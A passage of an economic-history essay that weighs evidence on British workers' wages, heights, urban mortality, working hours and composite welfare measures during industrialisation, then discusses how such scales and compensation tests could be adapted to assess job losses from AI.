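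Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who thought that the expanding textile trade soon absorbed displaced spinners. The Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor is more pessimistic and, according to a summary by AI Directory, cites research on hand spinners whose work disappeared and did not automatically return in a new form. Both accounts could be right for different people. A Lancashire family could switch from spinning to weaving, at least until weaving collapsed too, but a widow who spun for a living in a southern village could not.

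Acemoglu and Johnson cite Jane Humphries's finding that child labour rose sharply among people born between 1791 and 1850, especially in factories and mines. Women and children made up most of the early factory workforce.

Even the careful adjustments that historians make for family size can make child labour look like an improvement. Suppose a weaver is the only earner in his family and supports his wife and four children. If two of the children go to work in a mill, the family has more money and the number of dependants per earner falls from five to one. Neither figure measures the schooling or health that the children have lost.

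Emma Griffin, another historian cited by Acemoglu and Johnson, argues that higher wages for men did not necessarily make their families better off until it became more common for men to act as breadwinners. She also finds that hunger was common in both rural and industrial districts.

### How long pay stood still, and for whom

On Lindert and Williamson's figures, slow growth ended in 1819. Acemoglu and Johnson date the end of flat wages to some time in the 1810s on Clark's series and to the middle or late 1820s on Feinstein's and Allen's. All the main series show steady growth from the mid to late 1830s. Average pay therefore stayed nearly flat for between thirty and fifty years, counting from the 1780s, when the two 1780–1840 comparisons begin. Improvement took longest on Feinstein's measure of family living standards, which had risen by less than 15 per cent by the 1850s. Humphries and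 Weisdorf's 35 per cent increase averages about 0.5 per cent a year, too much for pay to have been flat for all sixty years, though it is impossible to tell from a total for the whole period when the growth came.

Depending on which of these estimates is right, someone who started work in 1785 either saw higher pay in middle age or probably never saw it. The choice of estimate matters much less for handloom weavers, whose earnings collapsed whichever price index historians use.

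That collapse could easily go unnoticed in national averages. The 240,000 weavers were about 4 per cent of the roughly six million people at work in Britain in 1820. If weavers had started on average pay and everyone else's pay had stayed the same, a 59 per cent cut for the weavers would have lowered the national average by only about 2.4 per cent. By comparison, switching from Feinstein's price index to Allen's changes the estimate of wage growth between 1780 and 1840 by 6 percentage points.

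## Reading the evidence on heights and urban deaths

Historians use army records of recruits' heights and registers of deaths to learn whether children were hungry, ill or overworked, which wage figures don't show. Both sources suggest that British children's health worsened in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. Specialists still disagree about how much it worsened and whether industry was the cause.

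### What adult height measures

Steckel and Floud (1997), in *Introduction to "Health and Welfare during Industrialization"*, explain that height reflects net nutrition, the food left over after work and illness. A child who works long shifts in a mill can therefore end up shorter than one who eats the same meals but doesn't work. Badly fed children also catch infections more easily, and infections reduce the nutrients they absorb.

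Hardship does the most harm at the ages when children would otherwise grow fastest, which are infancy and adolescence. Growth in adolescence peaks at about half the infant rate. A child who goes short of food for a while can catch up later, and badly fed children may keep growing for several extra years. Only long and severe deprivation leaves people short as adults, so a brief slump may not show up in average adult height at all. Genes strongly affect a person's height, but they explain little of the difference in average height between most populations.

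Adult height is also delayed evidence, because it can't be measured until people finish growing. The average height of men born in 1830, for example, reflects conditions between about 1830 and 1850. Historians usually list heights by year of birth, so a fall "in the 1830s" normally means that men born in that decade were short when they enlisted in the 1850s.

### Three accounts of British recruits

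In *Height, Health, and History*, Floud, Wachter and Gregory (1990) assembled the heights of recruits to the British Army and the Royal Marines, and of poor boys taken in by the Marine Society, a charity. According to *Health, Height and Welfare*, a later review of the evidence, average height rose slowly for men born between the middle of the eighteenth century and the first quarter of the nineteenth. It fell for those born in the second quarter, then rose again from the 1850s.

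John Komlos, another economic historian, reanalysed the army records without the Marines and argued that heights had already begun to fall in the second half of the eighteenth century. Cinnirella (2008), in *Optimists or pessimists?*, found a substantial decline throughout 1740 to 1865, which only men born between 1805 and 1814 partly escaped. Cinnirella suggests that the enclosure of common land and the loss of cottage industry explain some of the early fall, which also fits the figures for food prices and farm wages. Harris, Floud and Hong (2014) dispute that heights or food supplies dropped dramatically in the late eighteenth century.

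The accounts conflict about people born before 1800, but Floud and Cinnirella both find that heights fell among those born between 1825 and 1850. Both rely heavily on data from men who chose to enlist.

Volunteer armies usually rejected men below a minimum height, which they adjusted as their need for recruits changed. The British Army's minimum was 65 inches in 1882 and 63 inches in 1883. Statisticians can correct for this by assuming that men's heights follow a bell curve and using the upper part to estimate the missing lower part. This correction accounts for men the army rejected as too short, but not for men who never applied.

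### The selection critique

Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, argue that these missing applicants could explain the whole decline. Men who were healthy as children tend to be taller and more productive, so they can earn more in civilian work. The army rewards those qualities less. Enlisting therefore appeals more to shorter men, so recruits are shorter on average than other men their age. When civilian wages rise, taller men gain the most by staying out of the army. The average height of recruits then falls even if childhood health has not worsened.

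Suppose a town has 100 men who are 165 centimetres tall and 100 who are 171. At first, 40 of the shorter men and 20 of the taller men enlist, and the average recruit is 167 centimetres tall. Civilian pay then improves, and only 30 of the shorter men and 5 of the taller men enlist from an identical group. The average recruit is now 165.9 centimetres tall, a drop of 1.1 centimetres, which researchers would normally treat as a meaningful decline over a decade.

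The change in recruits' average height equals the change in the population's average height plus the change in the selection bias. Army records show only the total. Adjusting for occupation doesn't separate the two, because the labourers who enlist may be shorter than the labourers who don't.

Evidence from Irish recruits suggests that the effect is real. Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda found that Irishmen who joined the Royal Navy and the East India Company were taller than English recruits, although Ireland was poorer. They attribute this to tall Irishmen having fewer good alternatives to enlisting than Englishmen of the same height.

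Bodenhorn and colleagues then compared 169 sets of historical heights from 40 countries. Some came from volunteers and others from conscripts, whom the authorities measured whether or not they wanted to serve. Average height fell by at least a centimetre in some decade in 20 per cent of the conscript samples, more than half of the volunteer samples and 70 per cent of the prison samples. After allowing for region, period, and the size and length of the samples, they still found volunteer samples roughly 40 percentage points more likely than conscript ones to show a fall. This is strong evidence that volunteer records produce false declines, but it can't show that the British decline is false. Britain had no conscripts in this period, and its early industrialisation may have harmed children in ways that other countries avoided.

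They also tested British records directly for selection. If selection played no role, men born in the same year who have stopped growing should have the same average height whether they enlist at 24 or 28. In two sets of British Army records, average height within a birth year varied with the date of enlistment, and this variation differed between birth years. So selection did affect the recorded heights. The test can't measure how much it distorted the long-run trend, and the biases could in principle cancel out.

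### Replies to the critique

Komlos and Brian A'Hearn objected that the results for one category in the comparison meant little because it mixed people as different as enslaved workers and baseball players. Removing that category hardly changed the gap between volunteers and conscripts.

The best reply uses American data. In *Sample Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, Zimran linked military records to the census and modelled who enlisted, to correct for selection bias. After the correction, men born in 1860 were still 0.64 inches (about 1.6 centimetres) shorter on average than men born in 1832. The correction changed the shape of the trend, so the critics were right that the bias matters. Mroz has questioned whether an earlier version of the method works when several hidden traits influence enlistment.

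The timing of British wage growth gives the critique mixed support. Men born between 1825 and 1850 mostly enlisted between about 1845 and 1870. Allen's figures show wages rising steadily by then, so selection should have made recruits shorter, and the records show that recruits did become shorter. But men born after 1850 reached enlistment age when wages were rising faster still, and recruits became taller. Either their childhoods had improved enough to outweigh the bias, or the bias was weaker than the critique implies.

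It is plausible that height fell among men born in the second quarter of the century, but nobody can be confident by how much. The earlier fall that Komlos and Cinnirella describe is more doubtful, because height specialists disagree about it. An assessor should not count either fall as a loss from recruits' heights alone. Death records offer a partial check, because civil registration applied to people of every height and occupation.

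### Life expectancy in the country and the towns

Between about 1650 and 1750, before the factories, English life expectancy fell to its lowest point since at least 1540. It then rose until about 1820, during the first decades of industrialisation, and stayed roughly flat until the 1870s.

Survival improved most in towns during the good years. In the mid-eighteenth century, between 300 and 400 of every 1,000 babies in London died before their first birthday, compared with about 180 nationally. Davenport finds that by 1850 even Liverpool and Manchester had infant death rates no higher than those of small market towns a century earlier. Smallpox control played a significant part, as did changes in how mothers fed their babies, at least in London, but historians can't fully explain the improvement.

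Even so, the urban penalty remained large. In 1837–44 the yearly death rate was 35 per 1,000 in the built-up parts of the Manchester registration district and 21 per 1,000 in its rural parts. The penalty existed long before mechanisation, but industrialisation exposed far more people to it. The share of the English population living in towns of 2,500 people or more rose from about 30 per cent in 1801 to more than half by 1851.

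This movement makes the flat national average harder to interpret. Suppose life expectancy is 42 years in the countryside and 32 in the towns. If the towns' share of the population grows from 30 to 60 per cent, the national average falls from 39 years to 36, even though neither place has become more dangerous. Davenport (2021), in *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*, reports the historian Robert Woods's conclusion that a flat average during rapid urban growth implies that the towns were becoming healthier. But Davenport's own figures show little improvement in the large towns between 1838 and 1870.

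A family that moved from a village to Manchester faced a greater risk of losing a child, even if neither place had changed. An assessor who follows the family will count that added risk, along with whatever the parents gained in wages, but comparing each town with its own past will miss it.

### The large towns in the 1830s and 1840s

Szreter and Mooney (1998) made the best-known case for an urban health disaster in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*. They estimated that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people averaged 29 to 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, lower than in the 1820s or the 1850s.

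Davenport shows that these figures were based on little data. The estimate for the 1830s came entirely from burial records in Glasgow, so the apparent fall from the 1820s depended on one Scottish city. The estimate for the 1840s came from two life tables, one for Liverpool and one for Manchester, published by the office where William Farr compiled the official death statistics. The Liverpool table used deaths from a single year, 1841. The Manchester table covered only the parts of the district that the office considered urban. The figures for later decades covered the whole district, so some of Manchester's apparent recovery came from the change in boundaries.

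Davenport recalculated life expectancy using seven years of deaths and the same districts throughout. The later columns in this table are Szreter and Mooney's own estimates.

| Life expectancy at birth, in years | 1838–44 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 27 | 25 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| Bristol | 33 | 36 | 43 |
| Newcastle | 35 | 34 | 42 |
| Sheffield | 35 | 33 | 39 |
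| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 38 |
| Bradford | 38 | 36 | 44 |
| Average of the seven | 33 | 33 | 39 |

On these figures, the large towns were very unhealthy and didn't improve for a generation, and the 1840s were not unusually bad. Health may have declined in the early 1830s, since no comparable figures exist for large English towns before 1838, but the evidence for a dramatic decline is weak.

### Scarlet fever and bad government

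If industrial towns did become deadlier, politics could explain it. Szreter argues in *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain* that rapid growth overwhelmed the institutions that had protected the poor. After 1834 the government cut spending on poor relief from about 2 per cent of national income to 1 per cent. The Public Health Act of 1848 was meant to push towns to build sewers and supply clean water, but local property owners refused to pay. Towns began to invest seriously only after reforms from 1867 gave many working men the vote. On this account, better government during industrialisation would have prevented many of the deaths.

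Davenport finds that deaths among children aged one to four rose in the 1830s in many kinds of places, which local politics can't easily explain. In Morchard Bishop, an isolated farming parish in Devon, 48 of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday in 1825–37 died before their fifth. In the districts around it, the figure for 1838–44 was 86. The areas don't match exactly, but the districts were about as thinly populated as the parish. Young children's death rates also rose in Paris and Marseille, in rural Scandinavia, and in Stockholm, which hardly grew in the first half of the century.

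Davenport mainly suspects scarlet fever, a bacterial infection that was common in the early nineteenth century but rarely fatal. It became much deadlier in the 1830s, probably because the bacteria changed. By the 1850s it caused 13 per cent of deaths between the ages of one and four in England and Wales. After about 1870 it declined in both crowded and sparsely populated districts, which fits a change in the disease better than it fits improved drains.

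Scarlet fever probably doesn't explain the whole rise in early childhood deaths. In the eight parishes that Davenport studied, the average chance of dying between the first and fifth birthdays was about 76 per 1,000 before 1837. In the surrounding districts afterwards, it was about 96 per 1,000. Scarlet fever caused only about 7 per cent of deaths at those ages in Manchester and Glasgow around that time. Even if all of those deaths were additional, they would account for about a third of the rise, or almost two-thirds using the national share from the 1850s. Davenport acknowledges that the Irish famine and denser, better connected settlements probably contributed too. Ships and trade also helped to spread scarlet fever, so economic growth may have contributed even to rural deaths.

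Szreter and Mooney (2020) reject the scarlet fever explanation in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends. A Reply to Romola Davenport*. They argue that the disease had no significant recorded impact until the 1840s and was deadliest from the 1850s, at least a decade after the turning points in urban mortality. Davenport replied in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* with new evidence that scarlet fever was already a major killer of children by the late 1830s, in the countryside as well as in towns. Even using Szreter and Mooney's method, Davenport found no dramatic drop in urban life expectancy.

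Davenport has the stronger case on the size and spread of the deterioration, but it is less certain how much of it scarlet fever caused. The argument doesn't absolve the town councils, since death rates that stayed high for decades may have been avoidable even if they weren't rising. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* still gives the older account, that life expectancy among the urban working class tended to shorten during industrialisation, and doesn't mention the dispute.

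### Coal smoke

Coal smoke is easier to attribute to industry. Hanlon (2015), in *Pollution and Mortality in the 19th Century*, had almost no direct measurements of air quality, so he estimated pollution based on which industries were in each district and how much coal they burned. He then compared these estimates with death rates across England and Wales. Industrial pollution explained 30 to 40 per cent of the link between crowding and mortality in the 1850s, and nearly 60 per cent by 1900.

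Polluted towns might have attracted poorer or sicker people, so Hanlon compared workers in the same occupation and found that they died at higher rates where pollution was worse. He also found that pollution raised deaths from lung diseases more than it raised deaths in general, as one would expect if smoke was the cause. He estimates that the growth of industrial coal use between 1851 and 1900 shortened average life expectancy by at least 0.57 years, a loss he values at a third or more of a year's national income.

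The national death rate fell after 1870 because infectious diseases were declining. That improvement hid a growing harm from industry, since deaths from respiratory disease kept rising for most of the period. But Hanlon's data begin in 1851, so they can't be used to test whether smoke made towns deadlier in the 1830s.

### Using these measures in a score

Manchester's life expectancy of 28 years includes the many people who died as small children, so it doesn't mean that adults usually died at 28. It also assumes that the death rates of 1838–44 lasted for people's whole lives. Babies born in 1840 who survived childhood lived on into the healthier decades after 1870, so the 1838–44 figures alone make their lives look shorter than they were. Assessing them as a cohort requires following their death rates as they aged.

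Height data naturally track a cohort, but army records cover only men who lived long enough to enlist. Death rates include children who died, but they miss chronic illness and stunted growth among the survivors. The two measures also don't always move together. Davenport notes that French and Swedish conscripts grew taller across the nineteenth century even though both countries also had a rise in child deaths. A scorer who has only death rates shouldn't assume the surviving children grew up stunted.

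The large urban penalty and the halt in national progress from about 1820 to 1870 are well established. Whether they count as losses from industrialisation depends on the comparison. The towns of 1850 were much healthier than those of 1750. Compared with a Britain without factories, their smoke counts as a loss, but much of the scarlet fever probably doesn't, because the disease also killed children in places with little industry. Compared with a Britain that had built its sewers in the 1840s, the loss also includes some deaths from dirty water, although the 1849 cholera epidemic was mild in most textile towns.

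## Putting income, health and working time on one scale

Between 1760 and 1800, English workers' real wages fell slightly and their working year grew much longer, but life expectancy rose by five years. After 1800, wages recovered and health stopped improving. No single one of these measures is enough to tell whether workers in 1850 were better off than their great-grandparents had been.

If an assessor lists the figures side by side, readers still have to decide which ones deserve the most attention, as the economic historian Daniel Gallardo-Albarrán argues in *Capital, Productivity, and Human Welfare Since 1870* (2024). In doing so, they make a value judgement without stating it.

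A consumption equivalent makes explicit how much a change in health, leisure or security matters to a person, by stating the percentage change in consumption that would matter as much. If a man would give up at most 5 per cent of his spending to have Saturday afternoons free, those afternoons are worth 5 per cent of consumption to him.

### The formula

In *Beyond GDP?* (2010), the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow developed the version that most historians now adapt. They imagine someone who must live as a random person in one country or another, without knowing how rich that person will be, how much they will work or how long they will live. In 2005, consumption per person in France was 60 per cent of the American level. But the French lived about three years longer, worked 535 hours a year per person rather than 877, and shared consumption more equally. With these differences included,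 French welfare was 92 per cent of the American level.

The same method can compare two periods in one country. In its simplest form, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one:

log λ = [(e₁ − e₀) / e₀] × u₁ + (log c₁ − log c₀) + [v(ℓ₁) − v(ℓ₀)] − ½(σ₁² − σ₀²)

Multiplying consumption in the earlier period by λ would make life equally good in both periods. If λ is 0.9, the change was as bad as losing 10 per cent of consumption.

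The first term is the proportional change in life expectancy, e, multiplied by u₁, the value of a year of life in the later period, measured in years of consumption. Researchers can base that value on how much money people accept for taking on a risk of death. The second term is the change in average consumption, c, on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, a 10 per cent rise counts the same for a poor person as for a rich one, so an extra shilling counts for more when it goes to the poor person.

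The third term covers leisure, ℓ. Jones and Klenow set its value from evidence on how people change their working hours when wages change. They count unpaid work at home as leisure, so a woman who lost her income from spinning and did more housework instead would appear to have gained free time. The last term subtracts for inequality, where σ² is the variance of the logarithm of consumption. When a few people consume a great deal, average consumption overstates what a randomly chosen person can expect to enjoy.

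Suppose life expectancy rises from 35 to 40 years while consumption falls by just under 10 per cent. Longer working hours lower welfare by 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, and σ² rises from 1.0 to 1.1. The net effect on welfare depends on the value of a year of life.

| | A year of life is worth 1.5 years' consumption | A year of life is worth 3 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | +0.21 | +0.43 |
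| Consumption | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Leisure | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Inequality | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total (log λ) | −0.09 | +0.13 |
| Consumption equivalent | 8% loss | 14% gain |

The value of a year of life also depends on how well people live, because u₁ includes their consumption and leisure. Jones and Klenow found that this value was so low in the poorest countries that living for 50 years instead of 80 made little difference to the score. They thought this extreme, and also calculated results using the American value for every country. The same problem arises in assessing early industrial Britain, because a formula that values years of life by what poor people could buy will count the death of a Manchester labourer's child as a small loss.

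### The result for England

Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong (2021), in *Optimism or pessimism?*, applied this method to English workers from 1760 to 1850. They combined real wages, life expectancy at birth, annual working hours and income inequality, and followed Jones and Klenow in weighting each by its effect on an average worker's expected welfare. Hours rose from roughly 2,500 to 3,200 a year. Allen estimates that the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, rose from 0.53 in 1759 to 0.60 in 1798. It stayed high until the mid-nineteenth century.

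| | 1760–1800 | 1800–1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages | Fell by almost 0.3% a year | Rose, and drove the improvement |
| Life expectancy | Rose by 5 years | Stayed at about 40 |
| Working hours | Rose sharply | Levelled off |
| Inequality | Rose | Stayed high |
| Welfare | Fell by about 0.3% a year | Rose by about 0.7% a year |

Gallardo-Albarrán (2022) explains in *Industrialization, health and human welfare* that in the first period, the gain in health more than made up for the fall in wages. Welfare still fell overall because working hours lengthened and inequality rose. It fell at about the same rate as wages, so the losses from longer hours and inequality must have roughly cancelled the gain in health. In the second period, rising wages account for nearly all of the improvement in welfare.

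Welfare rose 22 per cent between 1760 and 1850, or only about 0.2 per cent a year. That gain was a fifth smaller than the growth in national income per person. Better health added more to welfare over the ninety years than better pay did, even though health hardly improved after 1800. Someone who worked from 1760 to 1800 would have spent their entire working life in the bad period.

The measure may overstate the loss before 1800, because it combines workers' wages with inequality across the whole population. Jones and Klenow deduct for inequality because their average includes the rich. An average of workers' wages already leaves out the income of landlords and mill owners, so deducting for the gap between them and the workers risks removing that income twice.

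Gallardo-Albarrán's earlier study, *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution* (2016), found that welfare was already improving before the 1810s, almost entirely through better health. Both studies found that wages mattered most later on, but they differ on whether the first decades brought a gain or a loss.

The average also combines gains and losses that went to different people. Most of the increase in life expectancy during such transitions comes from fewer deaths among infants and small children. In the Spanish industrial town of Alcoy, Gallardo-Albarrán and a colleague found that improvements in health were worth half as much to adults as to children. An English labourer of 1800 could have worked longer for less pay and gained only a little extra life himself, while the score for the average person rose because fewer babies died.

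### How long people worked

The evidence on working time comes largely from criminal trials, where witnesses said what they had been doing when they saw the crime. Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, treated these statements like a modern survey that pages people at random moments and asks what they are doing. If 45 per cent of witnesses were at work during the sixteen waking hours, the average day included about 7.2 hours of work. Crimes do not happen evenly through the day, so Voth gave extra weight to the hours with few reports.

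The method gives annual working hours, for men only, of 2,576 in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. An increase is well supported, but its size is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise between 1760 and 1830 is wide, from 138 to 1,422 hours, partly because the 1830 sample contains only 194 witnesses, 28 of them from the north. Voth calls 23 per cent the most likely increase, though the hours for 1760 and 1830 imply 30 per cent.

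Lost leisure may have cancelled almost all the material gains made between 1760 and 1831. Consumption per person grew by 0.38 per cent a year, but when Voth deducted the value of the lost leisure, growth fell to about 0.05 per cent a year, or less than 4 per cent over the whole period.

The evidence that machines caused the longer hours is weaker. Voth's estimates by industry show large increases in farming and in trade and services, but not in manufacturing, where men already worked about 3,600 hours a year around 1750. The samples are tiny, with only 19 farm witnesses in the first period. But if the pattern is right, most of the increase happened outside factories, and an assessor who compares England's actual history with one without machines should not attribute the whole increase to machines.

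Some people may have chosen to work more to buy new goods, while others needed the money for bread. For those who chose freely, the extra pay must have been worth at least as much as the leisure they gave up. An assessor who counts the longer hours as a loss therefore has to include the pay for them, which a wage series that assumes a fixed working year would leave out.

### Williamson and the price of squalor

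Wages can also put a price on the dirt and disease of the towns. If labourers can choose between a healthy town and a filthy one, employers in the filthy one have to pay extra to attract them, and the extra pay measures how much they mind the filth. Suppose that, after allowing for rents and prices, labourers earn 15 shillings a week in a healthy town and 15 shillings and 3 pence in an unhealthy one. By this method, the harm they suffer from the squalor is equivalent to less than 2 per cent of their pay.

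Williamson (1981), in *Urban Disamenities, Dark Satanic Mills, and the British Standard of Living Debate*, asked how much of the higher pay for unskilled work in cities was compensation of this kind. He used infant mortality to stand for urban squalor, because it differed more between town and country than death rates at other ages did. Between 1813 and 1830, infant mortality in six large towns was 1.73 times the average for England and Wales, while mortality at all ages was 1.39 times the average. Williamson concluded that the effect on wages was trivial. He took up the subject again the following year in an article titled *Was the industrial revolution worth it?*

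The method has the advantage of relying on the choices of people who lived at the time instead of a historian's opinion about what they should have minded. But unless migrants knew what they were accepting and had somewhere better to go, small wage differences don't show that squalor did little harm.

Before 1837, nobody published reliable death rates for the large towns. Migrants could see the smoke and smell the drains, but they could hardly have known how much more likely a baby was to die there. If they underestimated the danger, they would have accepted too little extra pay to compensate for it.

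Some workers also lacked good alternatives. A hungry labourer from Mayo might have taken the first job he could find in Manchester without demanding extra pay for the risk. Very poor people also accept small sums for large risks because they need the money, so a low pay premium for risk can be a sign of poverty. Towns with many mills also offered work to wives and children, so a family might have accepted a lower wage for the father because its total income was higher.

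The hardest objection to answer is that Williamson measures squalor by the death rate of infants, but the extra pay went to their parents. At most, that pay measures what parents would accept for a greater risk of losing a child, and it leaves out what the child lost. The young children whose death rates Davenport found rising in the 1830s had no say in where they lived. Many adults had not chosen to move to the towns either, because they were born there.

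Later research on coal smoke also makes "trivial" hard to accept. *Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution* shows that local industrial coal use substantially slowed employment growth in British cities between 1851 and 1911. Smoke may therefore have affected towns' growth more than their wages. Hanlon also attributes a substantial loss of life to coal smoke. These studies cover only one kind of squalor, and a later period than most of the dispute about living standards. Still, an assessor should treat Williamson's figure as a minimum estimate of how much adult migrants minded the squalor, and count the children's deaths separately.

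### How much the weights matter

In *Some dimensions of the 'quality of life' during the British industrial revolution* (1997), Crafts showed that judgements about living standards in this period are sensitive to the weights. He also argued that historians had given heights too much importance, and that considering more than wages need not lead to a pessimistic conclusion. He considered urban mortality the worst part of the record and suggested that it reflected the difficulty of paying for local public services.

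Measures with different components and weights have given very different results. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations introduced in 1990, gives equal weight to income, health and education. In Gallardo-Albarrán's survey, Crafts's version of the index for Britain rises by almost 50 per cent between 1760 and 1850, mostly after 1800. When Voth replaced life expectancy with average height, the index rose by almost 20 per cent, nearly all of it before 1820, so this change alone reversed the order of the good and bad decades.

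These percentages are not comparable with a 22 per cent gain in consumption-equivalent welfare. The index scores each component by its position between a fixed minimum and maximum, so its growth depends partly on where those limits are. With a minimum income of 100 dollars, an income of 22,000 dollars scores 0.81 if the maximum is 75,000 and 0.87 if it is 50,000. A consumption equivalent does not need these limits, but it depends on how much people value health. Gallardo-Albarrán warns that this value has risen over time, so applying today's valuation to the eighteenth century can make life expectancy dominate the result.

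Heights are especially hard to include. Harris (2021) recounts in *Anthropometric History and the Measurement of Wellbeing* that Crafts objected that nobody can measure an exchange rate between height and income. Adding height to a measure that already includes food and life expectancy would also count some of the same hardship twice. Every such measure has a milder double-counting problem, because higher pay is valuable partly because it buys food and shelter that keep people alive.

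The best response is to report a range of results and the weight at which the conclusion changes. In the invented example above, people are better off only if a year of life is worth more than about 2.1 years' consumption. Readers who disagree about the value of life can then see whether their disagreement affects the conclusion.

In England, wages rose after 1800 while the other three components hardly changed, so welfare improved under any sensible set of weights, provided the wage series is right. Before 1800, health moved in the opposite direction from the other three components, so whether welfare rose or fell depends on the weights. The claim that welfare fell in the late eighteenth century is therefore much less secure than the claim that it rose in the early nineteenth.

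### Control, status and what workers wrote

Harris quotes the economist Amartya Sen: "You could be well off, without being well." The historian E. P. Thompson made a similar argument about industrial workers in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). He described "intensified exploitation, greater insecurity and increasing human misery", a phrase that the American Institute for Economic Research quotes critically in *The Great Enrichment Was Enriching from the Start*. Thompson argued that people could consume a little more and still experience the change as a catastrophe, because they lost their independence, their customs and their standing. Evidence of higher wages cannot refute this argument, because he did not deny that average material standards rose slightly between 1790 and 1840.

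We can price some of this loss the way Williamson priced squalor. At 1820 wages, a handloom weaver who turned down a factory job gave up 25 pence a week, so working at home was worth at least a quarter of his earnings to him. That is more than the entire average welfare gain between 1760 and 1850. But the estimate applies only to weavers who were offered a factory job, and the factories had too few jobs for most weavers. It also doesn't cover weavers who went into the mills and hated it.

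Workers' own accounts are a more direct source, and they are mixed. For *Liberty's Dawn* (2013), Emma Griffin read more than 350 working-class autobiographies and found that many men remembered industrialisation as a time of steadier work and greater freedom. With regular wages they could marry younger, leave a bad master, and take part in chapels, clubs and politics. Women gained much less, and children often started work earlier. Jane Humphries also used working-class autobiographies, and her findings about child labour are gloomier.

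Workers who wrote autobiographies were not typical. They could write, most were men, and many had done well enough to think their lives worth recording. People who died young or ended in the workhouse seldom left an autobiography. Even so, Griffin's evidence seriously challenges the assumption that factory work always reduced workers' freedom. A farm servant who lived in his master's house could have more control over his life after moving to a mill town, while a weaver who made the same move had less. An assessor should record autonomy separately for each group rather than deduct a fixed amount for everyone who entered a factory.

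### Adapting the scale to AI

The existing formula would mismeasure job loss, the most obvious harm from AI, because it counts all time outside paid work as leisure. A worker who loses a job therefore appears to gain about forty free hours a week. An assessor would have to separate the free time people want from involuntary unemployment, and give the unwanted time little or no value, or a negative one.

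Security and control over work each need their own component too. Two people can earn the same over ten years, but one may spend those years expecting to be replaced. For young people, the scale should include the chance to learn a trade, because a beginner whose first job is checking a machine's output may earn a normal wage now but have fewer skills to sell later.

The formula would also miss some of the gains. Consumption figures record what people spend, so a free AI tutor or translator adds almost nothing to them, however useful it is. An assessor could ask users how much they would have to be paid to give up the service for a month, though the answers would be rough and partly reflect the users' wealth. Life expectancy would eventually rise if better diagnosis prevented deaths, but it would not capture reductions in pain or disability, which Jones and Klenow left out of their measure.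 Years of healthy life would therefore be a better component than years of life.

Free services and better care may reach almost everyone, while lost jobs and lost control fall on a much smaller group. The assessor should therefore calculate the consumption equivalent for displaced workers separately before combining it with everyone else's. A free tutor worth 2 per cent of consumption benefits a displaced translator, but it makes up for little of a 40 per cent fall in earnings.

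## Scoring by the end state

To score a transition by its end state, an assessor picks a date when the technology's effects on work and incomes have settled, then compares people's welfare at that date with what it would have been in the chosen counterfactual. If welfare is higher, the transition went well. Earlier hardship counts only if it still affects welfare at that date. With 1870 as the date and a Britain without machines as the comparison, industrialisation was almost certainly a success for British workers.

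The best argument for the rule is that lasting gains reach far more people than temporary losses do. Suppose a million people each lose £50 a year for thirty years, and afterwards 20 million people each gain £10 a year permanently. The losses total £1.5 billion and the gains are £200 million a year, so the total gains overtake the losses after seven and a half years. Over a century or two the losses hardly affect the total, so an assessor who looks only at the end state will usually reach the right answer.

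The alternative, protecting everyone from loss, would also stop most growth. Economists call a change that helps someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. Kanbur (2005), in *Pareto's Revenge*, points out that almost no policy meets this standard. Few new machines would meet it either. If those who stood to lose had held a veto, hand spinners could have blocked the spinning machines that gave handloom weavers their best years.

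### The compensation test

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for approving changes that leave some people worse off. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. According to Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought an economist could recommend repeal without deciding whether anyone should compensate the landowners, because that was a political question.

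Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, admitted that reformers had usually not compensated the losers, so progress had accumulated "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He wanted economists to consider each reform together with a plan for compensation, including any harm the plan might do to production. But he had less sympathy for people who lost out to inventions, and suggested in a footnote that they should have allowed for the risk and that this argument was probably decisive.

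That is harsh on the weavers. Even Ricardo had not seen the danger by 1819, so a boy who learned to weave in 1795 could hardly have foreseen it. Hicks's argument applies better to people who took up weaving after its pay had begun to fall.

The test also has a logical flaw, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. A change can pass the test, and then undoing that change can pass too. Suppose Ann has two loaves and Ben has one shirt, and a change leaves Ann with one loaf and Ben with two shirts. Both would rather have one loaf and one shirt than two of either. The change passes because Ben could then give Ann a shirt, which would leave her better off than before the change and him no worse off. Undoing it also passes because Ann, with her two loaves back, could give one to Ben. He would prefer a loaf and a shirt to two shirts, and she would still have as much as she had after the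 change.

Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. Paul Samuelson wanted a stricter test, in which the new situation had to offer more however people divided the goods. A change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test when the change brings more of some goods and less of others. Most goods become more plentiful over a whole transition, so this problem is less serious than for small reforms, although clean air and free time became scarcer in industrial Britain.

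Sen made a more damaging objection in a 2000 article on cost-benefit analysis, where he called compensation tests "either redundant or unconvincing". If the winners do compensate the losers, the test is unnecessary, because the losers are no worse off and the change is a Pareto improvement. If they don't, it is hard to see why the losers should care that the winners could have paid. *Pareto's compensation principle* (Kemp and Pezanis-Christou, 1999) shows that Vilfredo Pareto took a similar view in 1894, when he argued that compensation should count only if it is carried out.

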